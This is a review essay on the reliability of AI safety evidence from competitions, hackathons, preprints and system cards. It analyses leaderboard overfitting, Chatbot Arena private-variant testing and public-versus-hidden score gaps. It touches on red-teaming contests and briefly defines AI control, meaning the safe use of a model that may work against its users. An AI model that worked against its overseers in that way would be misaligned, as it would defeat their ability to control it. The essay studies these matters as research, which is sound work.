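# How much AI safety evidence comes from competitions, hackathons and grey literature, and how reliable it is

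## What counts as a competition, a hackathon and grey literature in AI safety

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, and how to tell in advance whether a given system will. In most sciences, evidence appears in journals after other researchers have reviewed it. In AI safety, much of it comes from contests with cash prizes, weekend events where teams build and present a project, papers posted online without review, and reports that AI companies publish about their own models. How far to trust a result from any of these sources depends largely on who set and scored the task, and on whether an outsider read the write-up before publication.

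### Competitions and hackathons

In a competition, outsiders submit work for a prize or a rank, and an automatic test or a panel of judges scores it. Competitions relevant to AI safety follow one of three designs, each of which produces a different kind of finding.

In one design, entrants submit a program and the organisers run it on data the entrants have not seen. The organisers usually split this data into a public test set and a hidden one. Entrants see their scores on the public set throughout the contest, often on a leaderboard (a public ranking of entries by score), and the organisers use the hidden set for the final ranking. The split guards against overfitting, meaning gains on one particular test that do not carry over to new data of the same kind. For example, an entrant who submits fifty versions and keeps the one with the best public score has partly selected for luck, which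 is unlikely to carry over to the hidden set.

A clear example of a competition, though from outside AI safety, is the quarterly forecasting tournament in *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI forecasting bots. Experts write the questions, each bot must forecast without human help, and the organisers rank the bots by accuracy and share out $50,000. Nobody can tune a bot to the answers, because the answers do not exist yet, but the bots do post their forecasts and reasoning in threads that every participant can read. The tournament measures how well the bots forecast relative to each other on these questions.

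Other competitions invite entrants to attack a running model. This is called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) traces the term from military war games through cybersecurity. Entrants try to get the model to do something its developer forbids, and human or automated judges decide which attempts worked. The company Gray Swan runs contests of this type. One confirmed break proves that a weakness exists, but CSET stresses that failing to find one proves much less, because the next attacker may try something different. Organisers often report an attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts, but this figure means little unless they define an attempt. For example, if an attacker sends 200 messages over ten conversations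 and breaks the model once in each of four conversations, the rate is 2% per message and 40% per conversation.

In other competitions, a panel awards prizes for written ideas or datasets. In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran an AI Worldviews Contest, asking for considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 submissions. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on an earlier forecasting tournament, so prize money in this field sometimes rewards grey literature that already exists. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which sought datasets on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, also used judges, but unlike an essay, a dataset can be run on later models by anyone. A panel's award shows that the judges found an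 entry persuasive or useful, but it doesn't measure whether the entry is right.

A hackathon is a short event, usually a weekend, in which teams build and present a project, usually a prototype or a short report. Hackathons overlap with competitions because judges may rank the projects. Some teams continue their work after the event. Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) credit a forecasting hackathon hosted by Apart Research, which runs such events, with starting their project, and Apart Labs then helped to fund and support the work. A "hackathon project" can therefore mean a weekend's work or the months of research that followed it.

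### Who checks a document before release

Savić (2025), in *Challenges in Evaluating the Quality and Credibility of AI-Generated Grey Literature*, defines grey literature as recorded information that commercial publishers do not control and that reaches the public without traditional peer review. Savić includes conference papers, which fits many fields but not computer science, where most peer review happens through conferences. In AI safety, conference proceedings therefore belong with journals, and the core of the grey literature is company reports, evaluator reports and forum posts.

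Preprints, research papers posted publicly before or without peer review, are a borderline case because they meet Savić's definition of grey literature when posted, but many are later peer reviewed. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, later appeared in a reviewed venue, and adds that most revisions between preprint and publication are minor. It makes sense to count preprints separately from other grey literature wherever the data allow.

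Peer review is a limited check. A few researchers read the manuscript and judge whether the methods could support the conclusions and whether the work is new. They do not normally reproduce the results, which means running the same code and data again to see whether they give the reported result, or replicate them, which means testing the same claim with new data, new models or a stronger test. Reviewers are also supposed to judge without knowing who wrote the paper, but Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which over a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted searching online for the papers they were reviewing. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in Transformer about the field's institutions, overworked academics hand reviews to ChatGPT often enough that ICML, a major machine learning conference, expanded its ethics statement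 to condemn the practice.

Other documents get less outside scrutiny than that, though the amount varies:

- **Preprints.** Servers screen for things like plagiarism and offensive content and usually post a paper within days. There is now one exception. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after what *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) describes as a surge of AI-generated submissions. Papers reporting new experiments still go up unreviewed.
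- **System cards.** A system card is a developer's own report on the tests and risks of a model it releases. The developer chooses the tests and decides what to print, even where outsiders contribute results. Little is public about how companies check such documents. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review of papers and blog posts to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments mostly concerned optics rather than rigour. That is one anonymous recollection, and it is not about system cards in particular, but the same pressures presumably bear on a document that accompanies a product launch.
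- **Evaluator reports.** These come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit set up to test frontier models. The evaluator is not selling the model, which is a real advantage over a system card. Its own staff still check the report, and it needs the developer's permission to test anything unreleased. Transformer also points out that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories.
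- **Forum posts.** On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, criticism comes from commenters after publication. The more selective AI Alignment Forum screens people rather than texts: an author must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, and a professional job in the field is not enough.

### Why the field leans on these sources

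Researchers most readily give speed as their reason for preprinting. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Preprinting is also common well beyond AI safety. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described it as a norm of their community. Interviewees also mentioned career pressure and the fear that somebody else would publish first.

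Access to models matters at least as much. Only developers and the people they let in can use the developers' best models before release, and they mostly publish reports, so a company or evaluator report is often the only evidence about an unreleased model. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on state-of-the-art systems, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

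Funding also encourages work outside journals. Government funders have shown limited interest in alignment research, so many organisations rely on a small circle of private donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds. Such donors can pay for reports and training programmes that fall outside what journals publish, and can use prizes to reach people with no institutional post.

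The last reason is historical. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace the field to communities that formed from the early 2000s around effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with given resources), longtermism (concern for the very long-run future) and existential risk. They argue that these groups merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine how it produces knowledge in four places: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. On their account, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, so a competition recruits people as well as generating claims. If they are right, the judges, entrants and readers of a safety contest may start from the same assumptions, which would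 make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among people without those ties.

The study is descriptive, however, and does not test the quality of the community's results. The community seems to have said little in response. When a user posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments, about readability, formatting and who had written the paper.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give a competing account of the field. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found a lot of work on noisy data, adversarial attacks and interpretability that continues older safety engineering and doesn't depend on assumptions about existential risk. But they searched databases of reviewed work, added preprints only by following citations from 11 influential papers, and left out the forums. Their review therefore provides little evidence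 about the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong analysis of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, gives better evidence that the field has grown beyond the organisations that started it. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 (56%) had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The analysis used a fixed list of organisations and missed some links, but hardly enough to explain so large a fall.

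### Three meanings of "how much"

The amount of AI safety evidence that comes from these sources could be measured as a share of what researchers produce, what other people cite, or what decision-makers rely on. These shares can differ widely. For example, hundreds of hackathon reports might go unread while a government department relies on a single system card to decide whether to adopt a model.

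Output is the most frequently counted aspect of AI safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. A later edition, covering 2019 to 2024, credits American organisations with 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

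These totals depend heavily on method. ETO defines AI safety research broadly, including robustness, explainability and bias, but it ordinarily excludes research agendas and studies of the field itself, and policy research is less likely to qualify. A trained classifier applies the definition to titles and abstracts. ETO's *Documentation* gives the classifier's precision as 73.1% (the share of flagged articles that human annotators also called safety) and its recall as 79.8% (the share of true safety articles that it flagged). If both held across the whole collection, the 45,000 flagged articles would correspond to about 41,000 true safety articles (45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798). But precision may be lower outside the annotated sample, which drew partly on safety-related conferences and so probably had a higher share of safety work than AI research at large. The American share also fell from 30%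 to 21% between editions that cover mostly the same years, probably largely because ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations.

The count includes preprints, because ETO treats them and working papers as articles. The underlying collection holds more than 280 million articles from five scholarly platforms, including arXiv. It lists no blogs or forums as sources, so a system card or forum post is included only if one of those platforms also carries it. The collection is also of little use for separating reviewed work from unreviewed work, because ETO merges a preprint with its published version, a quarter of the articles have no recorded venue, and when an article has several venues, ETO keeps the name that comes last in dictionary order.

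For a narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, and labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety. The difference between that number and ETO's 45,000 doesn't measure the amount of grey literature, because the paper puts fairness and explainability in separate categories and covers only three venues. Its count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which it describes as "a large part of safety work". Some topics rarely appear at the conferences. For example, only nine papers are about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users.

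*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks (standard tests for models) and listed 46 of them, or 24%, as arXiv preprints. The paper gives the share as 36%, apparently counting only benchmarks whose venue is known. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of AI agents, of which 37 (74%) were preprints, 10 had passed peer review and 3 were laboratory publications. Most of the 50 dated from 2025 or 2026, so some of the preprints may not have finished review. Neither paper's figures include forum posts or hackathon reports. Nobody appears to have counted what share of all AI safety evidence those make up, and Savić notes that the volume of grey literature is hard to estimate in any field because it is so varied and so many bodies issue it.

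Citation has been partly measured. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on US AI regulation and found that preprints made up 41.9% of their citations to research articles. These comments come from companies, universities and other outside parties, so they are not policy documents, which a government or official body issues.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of decisions rests on such evidence. Counting citations in policy documents would not settle the question, because officials can cite a report that did not affect their decision or act on a private briefing without citing it. The remaining option is to reconstruct decisions case by case.

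## Theory and simulation of leaderboard overfitting

When an automatic test scores competition entries, mathematicians can calculate how much a published score might differ from the true score. The possible error depends on the number of test items, whether entrants used earlier scores to choose later entries, and whether they published every score they received.

### Why a test set wears out

An entry's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind. Organisers can only estimate it from a sample, so luck affects every published score. An entry with a true accuracy of 80% might get 81% on one sample and 79% on another.

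Suppose an entrant submits two equally good versions, and one scores higher because its quirks happen to suit the particular test items. The entrant keeps that version and builds the next one on it, so the quirks carry over. If the entrant keeps only the changes that raise the score, luck adds a little more to the score each round. After many rounds the public score has risen, while the true accuracy may not have changed.

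Leaderboard overfitting can happen without anyone cheating or seeing the answers. The test items become less reliable only for entries that earlier scores helped to shape, so they would still give a fair estimate for a newcomer who had never seen a score.

### Entries fixed in advance

A large number of entries does little harm if entrants write all of them before seeing any score. For one such entry, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its score on n items missing the true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k entries, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every score lies within

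√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of its true value.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this inequality and later use data from a contest on predicting photo quality, run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. That contest had 3,600 public test items and 1,785 successfully scored entries. With δ = 0.05, 2k/δ is 71,400, whose natural logarithm is about 11.2. Dividing by 7,200 and taking the square root gives 0.039. If the scores were accuracies, there would be a 95% chance that all 1,785 of them lay within about 4 percentage points of the truth. (The contest's real scores ran from 0 to 2, which doubles the margin.)

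Extra entries widen the margin only slightly because k is inside a logarithm. For the same 3,600 items, the margin is 2.3 points for one entry and 4.9 points for a million. The number of items matters far more. A safety contest with 50 entries and 100 test prompts would have a margin of almost 20 points, even if no entrant looked at a score.

### Entries that respond to earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the entrant chooses an entry independently of the test items. An entrant who has seen scores knows something about the answers, so the inequality no longer covers their next entry.

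Blum and Hardt demonstrate leaderboard overfitting with an attack that uses no model. The task is to guess a list of yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that were right on at least half of the public items, and then submits a final list made by majority vote among them. The kept lists are on average slightly more accurate than chance on the public items, and the vote combines these small gains into a higher public score.

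In a rough calculation with 400 random lists and 4,000 public items, about 200 lists survive, and on average they are right on about 50.6% of the items. Their majority vote is right on about 57%, but its true accuracy is 50%, because it is still a coin toss on any new item. The formula for fixed entries would have allowed an error of only 3.5 points.

Blum and Hardt prove that the attack produces an error that grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), so a thousandfold increase in entries multiplies the error by about 32. They simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score improved steadily, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

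The square root of k appears because repairing the earlier argument requires counting every entry the entrant might have submitted after every possible sequence of scores. Each score can take thousands of values, so the count multiplies with each submission, and its logarithm grows in proportion to k instead of ln k.

Kaggle's main defences at the time were limiting how often entrants could resubmit, which keeps k small, and rounding the scores. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which gives no protection because the attack works whenever the rounding is finer than about 1/√n, or 1.7 percentage points for 3,600 items. Kaggle also ranked entrants at the end on a hidden set, and *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking them only on items for which no score was ever released. This protects the final ranking but leaves the public scores just as inflated, and some AI leaderboards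 never hold a final ranking.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is to release less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with losses, so lower scores are better, and uses a fixed step size η:

1. Compute the loss of the new entry on the public items.
2. If it beats the entrant's best published loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
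3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With η = 0.01 and a best loss of 0.20, an entry with a loss of 0.195 leaves the leaderboard unchanged and the entrant learns almost nothing, while an entry with a loss of 0.187 lowers the published loss to 0.19.

The Ladder only has to keep the published figure close to the true loss of the best entry so far. Earlier work, some of it by Hardt, had shown that estimating the loss of every entry is computationally infeasible once entrants make more than roughly n² adaptive submissions (under a standard assumption about hard problems). Since losses lie between 0 and 1 and each improvement must exceed η, the published figure can change only about 1/η times. This makes far fewer sequences of scores possible, so the counting argument works again. A larger η leaks less information but makes the published figure coarser. With the best choice of η, the error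 is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the entrant behaves. For 3,600 items, going from a thousand entries to a million raises this bound by only about 13%.

Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log(k)/n), even for fixed entries. The error the Ladder guarantees is larger than this, so a better guarantee might be possible.

η is hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step from the data. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. They call this test a heuristic, since adaptive entries break its assumptions too. In the simulated attack, this version kept the error within the range expected by chance among k random lists.

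They then ran the Ladder on the 1,785 real entries from the photo contest, and the rankings hardly changed. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth places swapped. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but weak evidence that it prevents overfitting, because this contest had hardly any. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public items than on the hidden ones, a difference that random splits of the data could explain. The test also reused entries from people who had responded to Kaggle's scores, and nobody knows what they would have submitted if they had seen the Ladder's scores instead.

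The Ladder is weaker when data are scarce. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, some of whom helped to run biomedical prediction contests, found an attack that defeats it. The attacker submits one simple model for each available variable and notes which one last improved the leaderboard score. The attacker then tries adding each remaining variable to that one, again notes the last improvement, and repeats. Every published improvement reveals a variable that happens to fit the public data.

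The simulation used 120 cases, split about equally between training, public and final sets, with 1,000 variables that had no real connection to the outcome. After ten rounds, the model's squared error on the public set was about 0.4, although a model with no predictive power should score about 1. This result is consistent with the Ladder's guarantee, which is very loose for a public set of about 40 cases. The attack needs nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would stop it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed a variant called LadderBoot, which adds noise by publishing a score averaged over random resamples of the public data. In their experiments it compared favourably with the original Ladder, but organisers must choose how much noise to add, and too much makes the score useless to honest entrants.

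Small samples are common in safety research, so this weakness matters more there than on Kaggle. But both attacks involve people deliberately inflating a public score, which doesn't help them win if a hidden set decides the prize. Theory can show how large the error could become under such an attack, but not how large it usually is, because that depends on what entrants do with their scores. Blum and Hardt note that people who only check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. This may help to explain why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

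### The best of several equal models

Choosing which scores to publish can make a score misleading, even if nobody adapts to earlier results. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 20 colours and no real link, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

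The same thing happens when a developer tests several models and reports the best. Suppose ten models are equally good and each measured score is the true value plus random noise. The model with the highest score is the one with the most positive noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest score exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 2.25 for fifty.

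Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that each give a harmful answer to 10% of prompts, and tests each version on its own random sample of 200 prompts. The standard deviation of the measured rate is about 2.1 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten measured rates would typically be about 6.7%. Each test would be sound, and the developer could report the lowest rate accurately, but readers who didn't know about the other nine versions would be misled.

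### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of selection distorted Chatbot Arena, one of the most widely followed AI rankings. On the Chatbot Arena website, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model (the Bradley-Terry model) turns the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of decisive votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

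Developers could test unreleased variants on the site under code names and publish only the one they preferred. To count these variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,900 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts are approximate. The researchers disclose that eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

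The paper first estimated the benefit of private testing by simulation. The simulation drew the scores of up to 50 variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200, took the highest, and averaged it over 100 runs. Testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. A revised version of the paper puts the gain at about 50 points from 20 variants, although the earlier figure still appears in parts of the text.

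Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its main objection, set out in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose that spread themselves. The objection is correct. The best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65, while the revised figure implies about 27.

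The operators also ran their own simulation, using real votes and identical models. The best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate almost the same thing and get 17.7 points, using a formula that overstates the effect when the number of variants is small. With 3,000 votes the standard deviation of a rating is about 6.3 points, which gives the following averages:

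| Equal models tested | Excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess in rating points at 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

The two sides therefore roughly agree that luck adds 10 to 20 points at most in these conditions. The live test is consistent with this. LMArena reports ratings of 1,069 and 1,054 for the identical model, with margins of roughly 20 to 27 points. If those are 95% intervals, the gap is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a larger one around a third of the time. Ratings are thus noisy enough for identical models to land several places apart, but one pair is not enough to estimate how much a developer gains on average by picking the higher rating.

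The remaining dispute is over how to treat real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues consider a case in which the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and they count the whole gain from picking the best as bias. On their assumptions, the best of 50 variants would score about 47 points above the average variant, with about 4 points due to luck and 43 to voters preferring that model. The operators argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. They are right that only the luck is an error for a user choosing between released models. Readers comparing companies' ability to build models have more reason to worry, because a company that tests 27 variants has an advantage over one that tests a single model. LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere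 test nine since January 2025.

Selecting for voters' preferences may also fail to improve anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a fixed opponent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, their accuracy was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the improvement may not appear in the real ranking. The experiment still shows that a developer can more than double a model's score on Arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge.

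LMArena has changed or promised to change some of its rules, starting before *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out. After a version of Meta's Llama 4 entered the ranking in April 2025, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters, and that they were updating their policies as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version describes one provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one model public, in second place.

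In their reply to the paper, the operators said they would state that every developer may test several variants, and would mark the models they had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 further votes. The paper's most urgent recommendation was to publish the score of every variant tested. The operators said they were considering the paper's recommendations, but they did not announce plans to do this, and they restated their policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. In a later introduction to the site, LMArena says it ranks only publicly released models with longer-term support but doesn't mention the label, so it is unclear whether the operators adopted it.

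New votes correct for luck, as a hidden test set would, but they do so quickly only if the operators exclude the votes that guided the selection. If the operators pool old and new votes, a score that luck inflated by 14 points over 3,000 old votes would still be inflated by about 9 points after 2,000 new ones.

Neither new votes from the same judges nor hidden test items can remove a bias in those judges. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated two companies that both sell training data and rank models on private tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the companies' experts. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. Both experts then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o was almost evenly split, but Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers by 489 to 314. Changing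 the judge moved each copy's rating by about 44 points, roughly three times as much as luck inflates the rating of the best of 50 equal models at 3,000 votes. This figure comes from a single pair of judges and may not be typical.

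## Public and hidden test scores compared in past competitions

Theory gives an upper limit on how much a public score can differ from an entrant's true performance, but only past contests can show how large the difference is in practice. An entrant who has overfitted to the public items should score higher on them than on the hidden ones.

A gap between public and hidden scores can have causes other than overfitting. The hidden items may be harder by chance, especially if there are few, or the organisers may have chosen items of a different kind. Contests that randomly split a large test set into public and hidden parts therefore give the clearest evidence about overfitting.

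### Kaggle competitions

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which compares public and hidden test scores in 120 classification contests. The researchers chose contests that had at least 1,000 entries and used one of five common scoring rules. In most of them, Kaggle had randomly split the test items into public and hidden parts. Entrants submitted predictions for every item without knowing which part it belonged to.

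The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and plotted each entry's hidden score against its public score. In 33 of them, the line through the points ran close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If entrants had overfitted heavily, their public scores would have kept rising while their hidden scores levelled off. The contest with the most entries, 35,247, showed little sign of a gap between public and hidden scores, even among its best entries.

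The researchers found smaller effects on closer analysis. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the top tenth of entries scored about one percentage point higher on the public items than on the hidden ones. In a speech recognition contest, scores were higher on the hidden items by a similar amount. The researchers also calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce gaps as large as those observed. In the four busiest contests, improbably large gaps were most common among the top tenth of entries and least common among each team's first entry, which is what overfitting would produce. But the insurance contest had almost 200,000 test items, enough to make even a trivial gap statistically significant. Some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change the conclusions drawn from the contests.

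Five of the accuracy contests had larger average gaps, and all five had either a very small test set or a split that was not properly random. One contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people, whose recordings the organisers had not mixed evenly between the public and hidden parts. Another had a hidden set of 100 items. With sets this small, chance alone can produce a large gap. If a model is right 80% of the time and each part has 209 items, as in one of the five contests, the gap between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of entries doesn't remove this error, because they all share the same split.

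The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to guard against overfitting. Safety contests often have a few hundred, so the small average gap between public and hidden scores on Kaggle may not apply to them. It also may not apply to leaderboards without a final hidden ranking, where a high public score is itself the goal.

Individual entrants sometimes overfit badly. In the 2014 Higgs challenge, almost 2,000 participants competed to find signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. It had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results had a sharp peak on the public data that did not appear on the hidden data. Eighth place is still a strong result in so large a field, so the public ranking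 had identified a good entry, though not the best one.

Other sources confirm that such cases exist but don't show how common they are. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of how well AI agents do in old Kaggle contests, found that entries sometimes overfitted the public rankings, so it uses the hidden ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, plots public and hidden scores over time for recent contests and for those with the largest average gaps, though the second group can't show what is typical.

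A change of rank is also weak evidence when the private test is small. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for search systems whose participants also ran their entries on additional queries, 45 of which served as a private test. The entry that ranked first on the 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on the private test, depending on the measure. With only 45 queries, chance could easily reorder close competitors.

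### New test sets for old benchmarks

Many AI leaderboards have no hidden test set, and researchers reuse the same test items for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether this had made scores unreliable on two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the second of which consists of small pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new test set for each benchmark by returning to the original source of images and copying the original selection process as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then used them to test models from about a decade of research.

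Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. To interpret the fall, Recht and colleagues divide it into three parts:

fall in accuracy = overfitting + change in the data + chance

Chance can explain very little of the drop, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. To separate the other two parts, the researchers compared older models with newer ones. Newer models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have lost more if overfitting were the main cause. They lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, a loss of 12.5 points, while the leading model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the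 models hardly changed.

The researchers concluded that the new images were simply a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy. Their argument does not rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score equally, but it does rule out the idea that a decade of progress consisted of memorising one test set. This evidence is not fully independent of the Kaggle study, because all four researchers worked on both.

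For safety, the fall in accuracy matters as much as the stable ranking. An old test set can show which of two content filters is better. But deciding whether a filter is good enough to use requires knowing its actual error rate, and a minor change in how people selected the test items raised error rates by more than ten points.

### Deepfake detection

Contests on detecting deepfakes (images or videos that AI has altered or generated to mislead) show the same difficulty in a task closer to safety. Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle with several partners and announced the results in June 2020. The best model on the public test set was right 82.56% of the time. The overall winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, ranked fourth on the public set and was right 65.18% of the time on the hidden one.

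The 17-point difference is between different models tested on different data, so it does not measure overfitting. Facebook made the public clips with paid actors, but added videos from the internet to the hidden set. These videos are more likely to be the main cause of the difference than overfitting, which rarely exceeded a point or two in large Kaggle contests with random splits. The lower score is the better guide to how the detector would perform outside the contest, though how good a guide it is depends on which internet videos Facebook chose.

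The organisers of a later contest, described in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026), tried to prevent overfitting and to check for it. Teams had to detect altered faces in images damaged by noise, blur or compression. The organisers released 1,000 unlabelled test images 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission, so nobody could improve an entry by watching its test score. Because a team could still have labelled the images by hand, the organisers ran the top seven entries themselves on a private set of another 1,000 images.

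They scored entries by ROC-AUC, a common measure for detectors. A detector gives each image a number for how likely it is to be fake and flags images above a threshold the user picks. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real images. The ROC curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real images wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher number than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

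| Team | Public test | Private test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.005 |
| INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.008 |
| AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.054 |
| HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 | 0.025 |
| acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 | 0.050 |
| Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 | 0.080 |

Hopf and colleagues report no major changes of rank and do not suspect that anyone tuned an entry on the test set. Only AntInternational lost places, falling from first to third, and its public lead over ShallowReal was far too small to be meaningful with 1,000 images. But its score fell by 0.054, which is too much to be chance alone. All seven entries scored worse on the private set, which contained an extra method of faking faces and two extra kinds of image damage. The teams had no test scores to adapt to, so this change in the data probably explains most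 of the falls. The winner's score barely fell, while the seventh team's fell by 0.08, a difference in robustness that the public scores had partly hidden.

### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

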